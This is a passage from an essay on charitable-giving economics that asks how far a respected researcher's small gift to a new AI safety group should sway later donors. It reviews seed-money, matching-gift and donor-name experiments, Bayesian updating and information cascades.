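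The time the researcher spent evaluating the group may be worth much more than her gift. Her judgment deserves more weight if she worked through the group's code for three days than if she glanced at its web page, but the donation page shows the same $5,000 in both cases. Someone planning a gift of that size also has little reason to spend $4,000 worth of time investigating first, unless she expects others to follow her. But if she learned about the group through her ordinary work, for example by writing a paper with one of the founders, she needed almost no extra effort to get the evidence, and even a small gift may reflect a lot of it. The program officer should ask how she knows the group before considering the amount.

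In principle, the researcher also risks her reputation, which neither model includes. In Andreoni's model, everyone learns the charity's true quality once the project exists, but by then the giving is over, so a leader who exaggerated loses nothing. If the same people met again in later campaigns, they could stop following her, but this threat works only if they can find out that she was wrong. People will probably notice within a year or two if the founders misuse the money, fall out or never publish anything, but they may never notice if the group's tests did nothing to make AI safer. Reputation therefore gives the researcher a stronger reason to avoid dishonest or incompetent groups than to avoid ineffective ones.

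A donor's published reasons can be more informative than the gift alone, because other donors can check them. If a researcher who gave to a group writes that she repeated its tests on two other models and got the same results, another funder's program officer can ask to see the code. Her replication would be useful evidence even if she had given nothing. Praise for a "great team" adds almost nothing to the gift itself. Reasons also help the officer avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the researcher gave because of a report the officer has already read, her gift should barely change the officer's view. She could still leave out unfavorable results, so the officer also needs to check for omissions.

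### How far one gift should change a donor's mind

Suppose that 30 of every 100 organizations like this one are strong. The researcher examines all 100 and gives to 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones. Of her 32 gifts, 18 go to strong organizations, so a gift should raise the program officer's estimate from 30% to 56%.

A quicker way to get this answer uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a gift is if the organization is strong than if it is weak. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. The rule is:

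odds after the gift = odds before the gift × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 30 to 70. Multiplying by 3 gives 90 to 70, which is again 56%.

Now suppose the researcher decides only half her cases on the merits. In the other half she gives out of friendship, with a 40% chance of a gift whether the organization is strong or weak. A strong organization's chance of a gift is now 50%, halfway between 60% and 40%, and a weak one's is 30%, halfway between 20% and 40%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7.

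| How the researcher decides | Gifts to strong organizations | Gifts to weak organizations | Chance that an organization with a gift is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the merits | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| Half on the merits, half from friendship | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| Always from friendship | 12 | 28 | 30% |

If the officer funds only groups that are more likely strong than weak, the gift is enough at 56% but not at 42%.

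Better judgment only partly makes up for the influence of friendship. Suppose that when the researcher decides on the merits, she gives to every strong organization and no weak one, but friendship still decides half her cases. She then makes 21 gifts to strong organizations and 14 to weak ones, and the officer's estimate rises only to 60%, barely higher than it would be for a researcher who makes many mistakes but ignores friendship.

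It would help much more if she disclosed which gifts went to friends. In the mixed case, she makes 36 gifts. She chooses 16 on the merits, and 9 of those (56%) go to strong organizations. The other 20 go to friends, and 6 of those go to strong organizations, the same 30% the officer started with. A short note on the donation page would let the officer take the merit-based gifts seriously and ignore the gifts to friends.

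Friends sometimes know things that others don't, such as whether a founder finishes projects or hides bad results. The example leaves this out, because in it the researcher is equally likely to give to a friend whether the friend's organization is strong or weak. If the researcher instead gave to 50% of friends with strong organizations and 30% of friends with weak ones, the officer's estimate after an unexplained gift would be 49%. A personal tie is therefore a reason to ask what the researcher learned from it, and doesn't by itself make the gift worthless as evidence.

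The officer has to guess all of these percentages, and a wrong guess about friendship can be expensive. Suppose the officer assumes that every gift was made on the merits and funds 50 organizations because they received gifts. The officer would expect about 28 of them to be strong, but if friendship decided half of the gifts, only about 21 would be.

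## Do announced early gifts raise later giving?

Economists have tested how donors respond to early money in real fundraising appeals. They tell some randomly chosen people that a charity already has money, then compare their giving with that of people who weren't told. In most of these experiments, the announcement raised later giving. But the early donor was anonymous or unmentioned, and the early money was large compared with the gifts that followed. By contrast, the researcher who gives $5,000 to a new AI safety group is well known, and her gift is tiny compared with the grant that may follow.

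### The Florida experiment

In late 1999 the University of Central Florida let two economists design a fundraising appeal for a new environmental policy center. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) randomly divided 3,000 households that earned more than $70,000 a year and had given to a charity before into six groups of 500. They wrote to each group asking for help to buy a different $3,000 computer.

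Some households read that the center already had 10% of the price, and others read that it had 33% or 67%. At each level, one group of 500 households would get refunds if it did not raise the rest. If the other group fell short, the center would keep its donations and spend them on other costs.

| Seed money | Total given, no refund offered | Total given, refund offered | Households that gave | Average gift |
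|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ($300) | $202 | $379 | 3.7% | $15.42 |
| 33% ($1,000) | $805 | $863 | 6.4% | $26.12 |
| 67% ($2,000) | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% | $39.87 |

Going from 10% to 67% raised the combined total from $581 to $3,260, nearly six times as much. The number of households giving and the average gift both more than doubled. Gifts over $20 rose from 13 to 69, while gifts under $10 fell from 21 to 6, so the increase in donors did not come just from very small gifts. Most of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, though the rise in participation from 6.4% to 8.2% could be. Refunds had a much smaller effect, raising total giving by about a fifth through larger gifts rather than more of them.

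The sixfold increase is more modest relative to the cost of the seed money. Each group in the 67% condition started with $1,700 more than a group in the 10% condition and gave about $1,340 more, so each extra dollar of seed money attracted about 79 cents. At that rate, the researcher's $5,000 would bring in roughly $3,900, which is useful but far less than a $600,000 grant.

Her gift is also far below the range the economists tested. It covers 0.8% of what the group needs, and the smallest share in Florida was 10%. Every household's letter mentioned some seed money, so the results can't show that 10% was better than no seed money. List and Lucking-Reiley were inclined to assume it was, but they allowed that it might be worse, because readers could take such a low figure to mean the fundraisers weren't trying very hard. Founders who announce they have raised $5,000 of $600,000 run the same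 risk.

### Did donors learn about quality, or see a nearer target?

A household in the 67% condition learned that someone had given the center $2,000 and that only $1,000 more was needed. The gift might make the center look better, and the smaller gap made it more likely that a $40 check would help buy a computer. Because the gift and the gap always changed together, it is impossible to tell from the totals alone which one persuaded people.

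In Andreoni's theory of fixed costs, seed money works by removing donors' worry that others will give too little. A promise to refund donations if the appeal fails removes the same worry, so seed money should hardly matter to people who have that promise. Yet among households offered a refund, more seed money raised the total from $379 to $1,775. List and Lucking-Reiley concluded that Andreoni's theory might predict the result correctly but explain it wrongly. They found Vesterlund's account of quality signals more promising, in which the university acted as the lead donor and showed its commitment to the center.

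This evidence is not conclusive. Writing a check takes some effort, and donors may not bother if the appeal will probably fail and their check will be returned. Being closer to the target could therefore encourage people to give even when they would get their money back if the appeal failed.

Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, tried to hold the gap constant. In June 2004 they wrote to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club in British Columbia, asking them to help pay for environmental classes for 200 more schoolchildren. They sent each of four versions of the letter to 750 people. All four promised refunds if the appeal fell short.

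| Stated cost of the classes | Lead gift in the letter | Amount still needed | Gifts | Average gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | None | $5,000 | 30 | $45.83 | $1,375 |
| $5,000 | $2,500, with no conditions | $2,500 | 37 | $43.78 | $1,620 |
| $5,000 | Up to $2,500, matching others' gifts | $2,500 | 36 | $34.31 | $1,235 |
| $2,500 | None | $2,500 | 34 | $27.79 | $945 |

Rondeau and List compared the unconditional lead gift with the $2,500 appeal that mentioned no lead gift. Both groups had to raise the same amount, but those who knew of the lead gift gave 71% more. Rondeau and List took this difference as a measure of the lead gift's effect as a signal.

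However, the classes also appeared to cost twice as much in the letter with the lead gift, and the stated cost seems to matter by itself. Without any lead gift, supporters gave an average of $45.83 when the stated cost was $5,000 and $27.79 when it was $2,500. People who read about the lead gift gave slightly less on average than people who saw the same $5,000 cost without it. The higher stated cost could therefore explain the entire difference in average gifts.

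Comparing the two $5,000 appeals avoids this problem but brings back the earlier one, because the lead gift halves the amount still needed. The difference between them is also small enough that it could easily be luck. The total was 18% higher with the lead gift because seven more people gave, out of about 750.

Rondeau and List then ran a version of the appeal in a laboratory with 240 students in groups of six. Each student divided $12 between a private account and a group fund that paid out only if it reached a target. When an "outside investor" had already put in half of a $45 target, students contributed $6.84 on average, compared with $7.53 when there was no investor. Students knew exactly what the fund would pay them, so they could not learn anything about its value from an early contribution. The result fits the view that lead gifts raise giving outside the laboratory by conveying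 information. But the students differed from the Sierra Club supporters in many other ways. They were dividing an experimenter's money, and almost all of them contributed something, while about 95% of the supporters gave nothing.

Bringing a funding target closer can still matter when there is nothing to learn about quality. In *Seeds to Succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2009), pairs of students at the University of Pittsburgh bought units in a shared project. Each unit paid both players 50 cents, but in some sessions only if the pair bought at least six. Buying all six alone cost a player $3.30 and returned $3, so neither had a financial reason to do it.

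When a project needs a minimum total, players who can't see each other's choices might in theory both buy nothing. In practice, they bought more than players who faced no minimum, apparently to make sure of reaching it. Showing the second player what the first had bought removed the worry about falling short and lowered contributions. When Bracha and colleagues raised the minimum further, pairs often failed to reach it unless the second player could see the first player's purchase. Early money therefore helped only when a project needed a lot before it was worth anything. That is true of a group that must raise $600,000 before it can open, but not of one that can start with one researcher and grow.

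### Lead gifts in Munich and North Carolina

The best field evidence that early gifts do more than bring a fundraising target closer comes from an appeal that had no target. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) describes an experiment with the Bavarian State Opera in Munich, which was raising money for a program that introduces disadvantaged children to music. The program consisted of many small events, so a donation was useful whatever others gave. In June 2006 the opera wrote to thousands of people who had bought tickets in the previous year. One group received an ordinary appeal. Another was also told that an anonymous donor had given €60,000 and that the program needed more.

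News of the €60,000 gift increased the average donation from €74 to €132. The median rose too, so the increase was not just due to a few very generous people. The share of people who gave was around 4% in every group, with no significant differences. Huck and Rasul concluded that people who already liked the program liked it more when they saw that someone else was committed to it.

Operagoers may well have inferred that someone with €60,000 to give had looked into the program. But a gift that large may also have made giving €74 feel stingy. Huck and Rasul thought social influence could play no role because the letters did not reveal what other people gave, but they did reveal one very large gift. The experiment therefore makes the target an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that donors learned about quality.

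The lead gift was also more than 400 times the average donation. Huck and Rasul note that a lead gift may need to be extraordinarily large to be convincing, as Andreoni argued. In AI safety, the early gift can be much smaller than later ones. A $600,000 grant is 120 times the researcher's $5,000 gift, and an Anthropic employee's $50,000 donation is ten times that gift.

A smaller anonymous gift had much less effect in North Carolina. For *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Charity* (2005), Landry, Lange and colleagues paid students to go door to door in the fall of 2004, raising money for a natural hazards research center at East Carolina University. Some students told residents that an anonymous donor had already committed $1,000.

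| | No seed money mentioned | $1,000 of seed money mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Households that answered the door | 446 | 453 |
| Share that gave | 25.3% | 14.8% |
| Average gift | $4.00 | $7.85 |
| Total | $452 | $526 |

Fewer people gave, but the average gift was larger, and the two effects almost canceled out. The seed money raised the amount given per household from $1.01 to $1.16. The average gift may have risen partly because small donors dropped out. If someone who would have given a dollar decided that a center with $1,000 didn't need it, the average among the remaining donors would rise even if none of them gave more.

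The results may also depend on which students went door to door, because each student used only one version of the appeal. Seven used the version without seed money and 12 used the version with it. Landry and colleagues asked other students to rate photographs of the fundraisers, and found that women who scored one standard deviation higher for attractiveness brought in average gifts 50% to 135% larger, a much bigger effect than the $1,000 in seed money had on the amount raised per household.

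### Seed money compared with matching gifts

Huck and Rasul also tested offering the anonymous donor's €60,000 as a match. The average gift was €101 when the donor promised 50 cents for every euro given, and €92 when the donor promised a full euro. Both are well below the €132 average when people were told that the money was already secured. Including the match, the opera received more per donor (€151 and €185), but the smaller gifts offset part of the match.

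The better choice for the charity therefore depends on the lead donor. If the donor will give the €60,000 in any case, the opera should announce the gift and ask for further donations. If the donor insists on a match, accepting is better than refusing the money. In the Sierra Club appeal, the unconditional gift also brought in more than the match ($1,620 versus $1,235), but there were so few donors that the difference could be due to chance.

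These results surprised economists, because simple theory favors matching. A later donor can respond to a lump sum by giving less, whereas a match adds to every dollar the donor gives. *Informative fundraising*, a preliminary draft by Krasteva and Saboury (2018), offers an explanation based on quality. In the model, a charity knows whether its own quality is high or low and asks a rich lead donor for either a lump sum (seed money) or a match. The lead donor can pay to investigate the charity's quality. Other donors see the type and size of the lead gift before they decide what to give.

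If the lead donor always knows the charity's quality, good and weak charities both ask for a matching gift, because the size of the gift reveals their quality anyway and a match encourages others to give. If the lead donor never investigates, the two kinds of charity look the same and raise the same amount whichever type of gift they ask for.

Seed money becomes a useful signal when the lead donor investigates only some of the time. A good charity can then ask for seed money instead of a match, giving up the encouragement a match would provide, because it knows an investigation would turn out well. A weak charity that did the same would also risk the lead donor discovering its weakness. Good charities therefore ask for seed money more often than weak ones, and other donors can reasonably treat seed money as a good sign.

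Krasteva and Saboury predict that new, high-quality charities will prefer seed money, while well-known ones will prefer matches because donors already know their quality. On this view, a young AI safety group would gain more credibility from an unconditional gift than from a matching offer.

That advice calls for some caution. Krasteva and Saboury built the model to explain experiments in which seed money had already done better, so those experiments are not a new test of it. They also describe the North Carolina study as evidence that seed money makes people more likely to give, although the share of households giving fell in that study. The Munich donors had all bought tickets from the opera house, so they already knew it, even if they didn't know the children's program.

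Other experiments show that matches can increase donations. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List sent letters to more than 50,000 past donors to a nonprofit. Offering a match increased both the number of gifts and the money raised per letter, but offering two or three dollars for each dollar given worked no better than offering one. *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* reports a field experiment with 40,000 potential donors in which announcing seed money and offering a match each increased donations.

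The Munich figures suggest a way to reconcile these findings. The one-for-one match raised the average gift from €74 under the ordinary appeal to €92, but people gave even more when the letter announced the €60,000 without offering to match their gifts. An offer to match also reveals that a large donor exists, and this news may explain much of the increase. A test of only the ordinary and matching letters could not have separated the effect of the news from the effect of the match.

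Income may matter as well. In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which matching raised total giving by 37%. He thinks poor donors respond more strongly to the price of giving. A meta-analysis by Clochard, Imai and colleagues found that when a match makes giving 1% cheaper, donations rise by about 2.4% on average, compared with less than 1% in Munich. However, the average includes laboratory experiments, and the meta-analysis compares matches with rebates, not with seed money.

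### How well do these findings hold up?

A sixfold increase is very large, and striking results often shrink when other researchers try to repeat them. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which draws on 21 reviews of 1,339 studies, estimates that fundraising techniques have an average correlation with giving of 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

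The Florida result is close to that average. Comparing participation at 10% and 67% seed money gives a correlation of about 0.1, because more than nine in ten households gave nothing in either case. An effect can therefore multiply a charity's income and still be little help in predicting how any one person will respond. Fundraisers who write to thousands of people can rely on the average response, but the founders of a small AI safety group may have only five or six serious prospects, too few to do the same.

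*Eight Mechanisms, Seventeen Years Later* (Bekkers, 2024) estimated that only 0.74% of studies on charitable behavior are replications and reported that these tend to find smaller effects than the originals. In a larger review by Bekkers and colleagues from July 2026, about 60% of replications reached the same conclusion as the original study, according to *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026). The team also used software to check the statistics in published papers. It found at least one error in 46% of the papers it could check, and in 13% an error changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Of these more serious errors, 70% favored the researchers' hypothesis.

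The review finds that donors give more when their gift is more likely to push a campaign past its target, which Lake describes as the logic behind seed funding. It also finds that telling people what most others give had weak effects or none when researchers tested it again. The researcher's $5,000 is too small to work as seed funding. It would have to change what people think of the group, and there is less field evidence that gifts do this.

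### Would professional grantmakers respond in the same way?

Most donors in these experiments gave less than $150. For someone thinking of sending $40 to a university center, avoiding a mistake isn't worth an hour of research, so it makes sense to rely on the fact that others have given. A program officer deciding on $600,000 can investigate and may have to explain the decision to a boss, so they have less reason to rely on the researcher's gift. An Anthropic employee with $50,000 to donate and little time may behave more like these small donors.

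The closest evidence on large donors comes from Levin, Levitt and List (2016), in *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*. In the fall of 2009 they wrote to 5,675 people, nearly all alumni, on the University of Chicago business school's list of wealthy donors. The school estimated that the typical person on the list could give more than $25,000 a year. The economists offered some people a match of one or two dollars for each dollar given, and sent others a signed copy of Levitt's new book, an invitation to a talk, or both. A control group received only the letter. They did not test seed money, but they reasoned that any money spent up front, on a match or a gift, could show that a fundraising drive was serious.

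Over the next three and a half years, people who had received any of these offers gave about $8,700 more on average than the control group, after adjusting for past giving and other differences. Much of that came from a few very large gifts. Leaving out one person who gave $10 million cut the difference to about $4,500. When Levin and colleagues counted every gift over $1 million as $1 million, which affected only 15 people, the difference fell to about $2,300 and could have been chance.

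The timing is also strange. The offers had almost no detectable effect in the two months before the matches expired at the end of 2009, and the large differences appeared after that. Levin and colleagues think the offers left a lasting impression of quality, but that would not easily explain why the two-for-one match raised later giving by about $17,000 per person and the one-for-one match by only about $1,100.

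The offers seem to have led some existing donors to give more, since all of the increase came from people who had donated to the school in the previous two years. They did not make wealthy people more likely to give. The offers also did not raise giving among alumni who had not donated recently, and everyone a new AI safety group approaches is in that position, because the group has no past donors.

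## Does it matter who gave first, and how much?

The seed-money experiments did not name the early donor, so they cannot show how much a respected donor's name adds to later giving. Measuring that requires keeping the amount the same and changing only the donor.

### Naming the Gates Foundation

Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested whether naming the donor behind a match affects how others give. They worked with TechnoServe, a nonprofit that helps people in poor countries build farms and businesses. In December 2009 TechnoServe wrote to 61,466 Americans who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter offered to add $2 to each dollar given. Half the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the match, and the other half said an anonymous donor was providing it.

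In the next three months, about 325 people responded to the letters that named the foundation and about 260 to the others. Naming the foundation raised the money received per letter by 42%, mostly because more people gave. Karlan and List also report two related experiments. In one, TechnoServe offered the foundation's match to some of its past donors and no match to others. In the other, Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, showed visitors a list of groups fighting child malnutrition and told some visitors that the Gates Foundation had picked the groups.

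| People in the experiment | Comparison | Share who gave | Money raised per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61,466 people new to TechnoServe | Gates match or anonymous match | 1.06% or 0.84% | $0.44 or $0.31 |
| 51,971 past donors to TechnoServe | Gates match or no match | 0.86% or 0.47% | $0.28 or $0.16 |
| 1,030,000 visitors to Charity Navigator | List with or without the Gates name | 0.0075% or 0.0078% | $0.016 or $0.007 |

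The experiment with past donors shows that the foundation's match raised more than no match, so the anonymous donor in the main experiment probably wasn't just putting people off. It can't show how much of the increase came from the foundation's name, because it introduced the name and the match together.

On Charity Navigator, naming the foundation more than doubled the money raised but did not make people more likely to give. If the site split its visitors evenly, only about 40 people in each group gave anything, so a few large gifts could explain the difference.

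Karlan and List think people took the foundation's name as a sign of TechnoServe's quality. The foundation can afford to investigate charities carefully, and small donors can benefit from that work by supporting the same charities. If this is right, the name should matter most to people who know what the foundation does. TechnoServe had rented its mailing list from other charities, so Karlan and List could check where many of the people on it had given before. The name had about five times as much effect on past donors to Accion and Freedom from Hunger, two antipoverty charities the foundation had funded, as on everyone else. In a separate survey, people who gave to charities working on poverty abroad were 15 percentage points more likely than others to know which causes the foundation supports.

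By the same logic, the researcher's name should most influence people who know her work. An Anthropic employee who has read her papers might give because she did, while a retired banker who has never heard of her would have no reason to.

Naming the foundation also seemed to have a lasting effect. From the fourth month to the end of the seventh year, 0.70% of the people whose letter had named it gave, compared with 0.53% of the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Karlan and List argued that a wish to imitate Bill and Melinda Gates would soon fade, whereas a belief that TechnoServe was good would last.

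But TechnoServe had rented the addresses for a single mailing, so people who did not respond received no further letters. The foundation's name brought in about a quarter more donors, and TechnoServe could then ask all of them again. Later giving would have risen even if these donors had forgotten about the foundation. The past donors all kept getting letters, and those who had been offered the match were about twice as likely to give again. That comparison again combines the effects of the name and the match.

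To measure beliefs directly, Karlan and List added questions to a national survey in July 2020. When people read that the Gates Foundation was one of TechnoServe's largest donors, the share who rated its likely quality as "very good" or "excellent" rose from 27% to about 35%. Mentioning an anonymous large donor had no such effect. However, the average rating rose by only 0.02 on a five-point scale.

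Some respondents also learned that the foundation had researched TechnoServe before giving. Among them, the foundation's name made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the quality explanation, because if people valued the name as a sign of careful research, telling them about the research should not have removed its effect. Karlan and List acknowledge that this weakens the result. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that the match worked mainly as a signal of quality. In the 2020 version, they say only that the evidence is consistent with this and does not rule out other explanations.

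### Experienced investors and beginners

Professional funders, who have more reason to investigate for themselves, may care less about who gave before them. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, tested a similar idea on AngelList, a website where startups look for investors. In the summer of 2013, the site sent nearly 17,000 emails about 21 real startups to about 4,500 investors. These emails normally describe the business idea and list any impressive facts about the founders, the existing investors and the startup's progress, such as revenue. Bernstein and colleagues randomly left out some of these facts and recorded who clicked to learn more.

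Investors clicked on 16.5% of the emails they opened. Including facts about the founders raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, while naming the existing investors raised it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. Investors' names could still have a modest effect, but only the founders' backgrounds clearly mattered to the average investor. A program officer who thinks the same way would pay more attention to the three founders than to the researcher who gave them $5,000.

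By contrast, beginners, the roughly 18% of investors who had never invested in a startup, responded to all three kinds of facts, including who had already invested. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that experienced investors may have learned that existing backers are a poor guide to success. Alternatively, beginners may be less sure that they can judge founders and sensibly rely more on other people's choices. Under either explanation, an Anthropic employee choosing a first nonprofit would be more likely than a program officer to follow the researcher.

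Experience may protect grantmakers less than it protects investors, though. A startup investor eventually finds out which companies failed and can learn which early signs were misleading, but a program officer in AI safety may never get that feedback.

The experiment also measured interest rather than investment. People who clicked were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to invest, but they may have been more interested in investing from the start. In AI safety, the comparable outcome is whether a program officer opens an application, and the results are little help in predicting whether the officer approves it.

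Investors' names had a clearer effect on job seekers. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues worked with AngelList's recruitment site, which randomly told some job seekers that a startup had a top-tier investor or had raised money recently. The same startup attracted significantly more interest when people learned about the top-tier investor, especially if the startup was at an early stage. News of recent funding made no difference. A respected donor's gift might therefore help a young AI safety group hire better people and become stronger, even if she knew very little about the group when she gave.

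Vulkan and Åstebro planned a more direct test of the effect of investors' names in *The wisdom of crowds in equity crowdfunding*, an experiment they registered in 2017. They planned to hide the list of a startup's top investors from half of about 41,000 members of Seedrs, a European investment site, and record how much each member invested. The registry entry, last updated in May 2017, lists no results, and they may never have been published.

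### High-status donors and founders who give to themselves

People may also follow a prominent donor without learning anything from her. In a laboratory experiment by Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), low-status players tended to copy the contributions of high-status players. Karlan and List cite this as support for the theory that small donors learn from large, informed ones. But people could copy a high-status person out of deference, or because they want to be associated with that person. If the researcher's admirers give for these reasons, their gifts reflect her fame, and the program officer learns nothing new about the group from those gifts.

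A first donor doesn't have to be famous to attract others. *Self-Donations and Charitable Contributions in Online Crowdfunding* (Liu, Gao and Rao, 2024) studied DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask for classroom supplies. Teachers can donate to their own requests, and they did so about 265,000 times in data covering 465,530 requests from 2004 to 2016. The average wait for the next donation was about 59 hours. After a teacher's own donation, the wait was nearly 9 hours shorter than after other donations to the same request, and the next donation was larger.

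These self-donations worked best when they were large and came early. They were also more closely linked to successful fundraising for teachers who had completed few projects, about whom donors had less information. Liu and colleagues argue that a teacher who gives her own money shows that she is committed to the project. About a fifth of the self-donations were anonymous, and these did not bring the next donation any sooner, which suggests that donors were responding to seeing that the teacher had given.

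Teachers chose when to donate, so something else could explain the pattern. A teacher might donate and then send the link to friends, who would have given even without the teacher's donation. Liu and colleagues found no change in website traffic around the time of these donations, but a few visits from one teacher's friends would hardly show up on a site with thousands of active requests. The comparison with anonymous donations is more convincing, though teachers who hide their names may also promote their requests less.

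It is also unclear whether the teachers who donated ran better projects. Of these teachers, 55% wrote to donors afterward about what the gifts had achieved, compared with 29% of other teachers. This suggests they were conscientious, but not that their students learned more.

Teachers who donate to their own DonorsChoose projects cannot get the money back, because DonorsChoose buys the supplies itself. But an AI safety founder who donates to their own project on Manifund may later receive the money as salary, so the gift is a much cheaper way to look committed. Liu, Gao and Rao caution in *Do Self-Donations Work in Fundraising?* that the effects of self-donation may differ when the money goes directly to the person raising it.

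### How one gift changes the size of the next

The size of a gift can influence other donors even if they know nothing about the person who gave it. *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution* (Shang and Croson, 2009) tested this in June and September 2003 on listeners who phoned a public radio station on the US East Coast to donate. Before asking for a pledge, the person who answered told some callers that another member had given $75, $180 or $300, and told the rest nothing about other gifts.

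Callers who heard about the $300 gift pledged $119.70 on average, 12% more than the $106.72 pledged by those who heard nothing. Only one of the 137 callers in the $300 group pledged exactly $300, but more of them chose $120. The $180 figure had a less certain effect. The $75 figure, the median gift in the previous year's drives, did not clearly change the average, but 24% of the callers who heard it pledged exactly $75, twice the share among callers who heard nothing.

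Everyone in this experiment had already phoned to donate, so the results are about how much people give rather than whether they give. The callers already listened to the station, so they probably learned little about its quality from hearing about another gift. In related work, Shang and Croson found that hearing about another gift changed people's ideas of how much others give and how much is appropriate, and that people whose ideas changed more also gave more. The amount callers heard therefore seems to have worked as a norm.

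The effect of the $300 figure was clear only among new members, who had no previous gift to guide them. A year later, 32% of the new members who had heard it gave again, compared with 12% of those who had heard nothing, so the larger pledges do not seem to have discouraged people from giving again. *The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment, which found no effect on donations. Most of its donors were renewing members, so it does little to test the result for new ones. Many of the people with new wealth will be making their first gifts to AI safety and may be unsure what amount is normal.

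Learning of a small gift can lead donors to give less. In *The impact of downward social information on contribution decisions* (Croson and Shang, 2008), 225 existing donors heard or read about another member's gift before renewing their support for the station. Those who learned of a gift larger than their own from the previous year tended to give more, and those who learned of a smaller one tended to give less. Croson and Shang expected the reductions to be larger than the increases, because giving less also saves the donor money, and they report that the reductions were larger.

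Some of the change may have happened anyway. People who gave unusually large amounts the year before were more likely to hear a figure below their own gift, and also more likely to return to a typical amount. But the finding fits research by the economists Smith, Windmeijer and Wright on online fundraising pages, where visitors can see earlier donations. They found that a large donation tended to raise the ones that followed and a small one to lower them.

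A gift can also be too large to serve as an example. In another experiment at the station, contributions fell when the figure donors heard rose from $600 to $1,000, around the 99th percentile of past gifts. This is compatible with Andreoni's argument that only very large lead gifts are credible, and with the success of the €60,000 gift in Munich, because those gifts came from lead donors, whom ordinary donors would not expect to match. The radio station's callers and letter readers were told about "another member" or "a member like you," which invited them to compare themselves with that person.

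### A respected name next to a small amount

The donation page shows the researcher's name next to the figure of $5,000. Her name could persuade more people to give, as the Gates Foundation's did in the TechnoServe letters, but the amount could lead them to give less, as low figures did at the radio station.

Suppose 100 Anthropic employees look at the page. Without her gift, 10 of them would give $50,000 each, for a total of $500,000. Seeing her name persuades another five to give, but seeing that she gave $5,000 makes $50,000 feel excessive, and the average gift falls to $30,000. The group then receives only $450,000 from 15 donors. The average gift would have to stay above $33,333 for the group to receive more than $500,000.

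These numbers are made up, and the real reduction might be much smaller. Someone with several million dollars in Anthropic shares may not see a researcher's $5,000 as a guide to how much to give. Her gift is more likely to set an example for other researchers with similar incomes, who would otherwise have given perhaps $2,000 or $10,000. Her $5,000 should matter least to the program officer, who will probably base the size of a grant on the group's budget.

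More donations would not necessarily mean that people thought better of the group's work. Of these studies, only the TechnoServe survey asked people how good they thought the organization was, and its results were mixed. The survey also asked about one of the world's best-known foundations, which has a large staff to investigate charities. A single researcher might be a better judge of an AI safety group than such a foundation, but many donors would have no way of knowing that.

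None of these studies tested a small gift from a named expert. The Gates Foundation was named but offered a large match, and the radio station's donors gave small amounts but were anonymous. The teachers on DonorsChoose gave small amounts under their own names, but to their own projects.

An experiment could show each visitor one of four donation pages for the same group. Each page would list an earlier gift of either $5,000 or $50,000, from either the researcher or an anonymous donor. Comparing the pages would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the amount, and asking visitors to rate the group would show whether their beliefs had changed. The experiment would need real gifts of both sizes to avoid deceiving anyone.

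It would also need a lot of potential donors. If 10% of the people who saw one page gave and 15% of those who saw another did, researchers would need about 680 people per page to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Four pages would take about 2,700 people.

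## When donors copy one another, how far wrong can they go?

A donation page may list a dozen donors, most of whom probably saw the earlier names before they gave. The list gives the next donor a strong reason to think well of the group if all twelve acted on private evidence, but it may contain little more evidence than two gifts would if most of them copied the first few. Economists have modeled this problem since 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee and a separate team of three published models in which rational, honest people make mistakes by copying one another.

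### How an information cascade starts

The simpler model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). An information cascade is a series of choices in which each person rationally ignores their private evidence and copies earlier choices.

Suppose donors consider the three-person group one at a time. Each donor gives or declines after seeing what earlier donors chose, but not why. The group is initially equally likely to be strong or weak. Each donor also has some private evidence, perhaps from reading a draft or talking to a founder's former colleague, which is right 70% of the time. Donors want to give if the group is strong and keep their money if it is weak.

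The first donor has only her own evidence, so she gives if it is favorable. Everyone can then tell that it was favorable, and the odds that the group is strong rise from even to 7:3. If the second donor's evidence is also favorable, he gives too. If it is unfavorable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he is back at even odds. We assume that a donor at even odds trusts his own evidence, so he declines, and his choice also reveals what he knew.

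The third donor sees two gifts and infers two pieces of favorable evidence. The odds are now 49 to 9. Unfavorable evidence of her own would lower them only to 7 to 3, so she gives whether her evidence is favorable or not.

| Donor | Chance the group is strong if own evidence is favorable | Chance if own evidence is unfavorable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 30% | Follows own evidence |
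| Second, after one gift | 84% | 50% | Follows own evidence |
| Third, after two gifts | 93% | 70% | Gives either way |
| Fourth, after three gifts | 93% | 70% | Gives either way |

The fourth donor knows that the third would have given whatever his own evidence, so he learns nothing from the third gift. That leaves him in the same position as the third donor, so he gives too, as does every donor after him. If the first two donors both refuse, every later donor refuses too. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third donor starts again from even odds.

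The first two donors are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, and the next two donors face the same odds. A cascade is therefore wrong in 9 of 58 cases, or about 16%, however many people join it. The chance that a cascade has begun is 58% after two donors, 82% after four and 93% after six.

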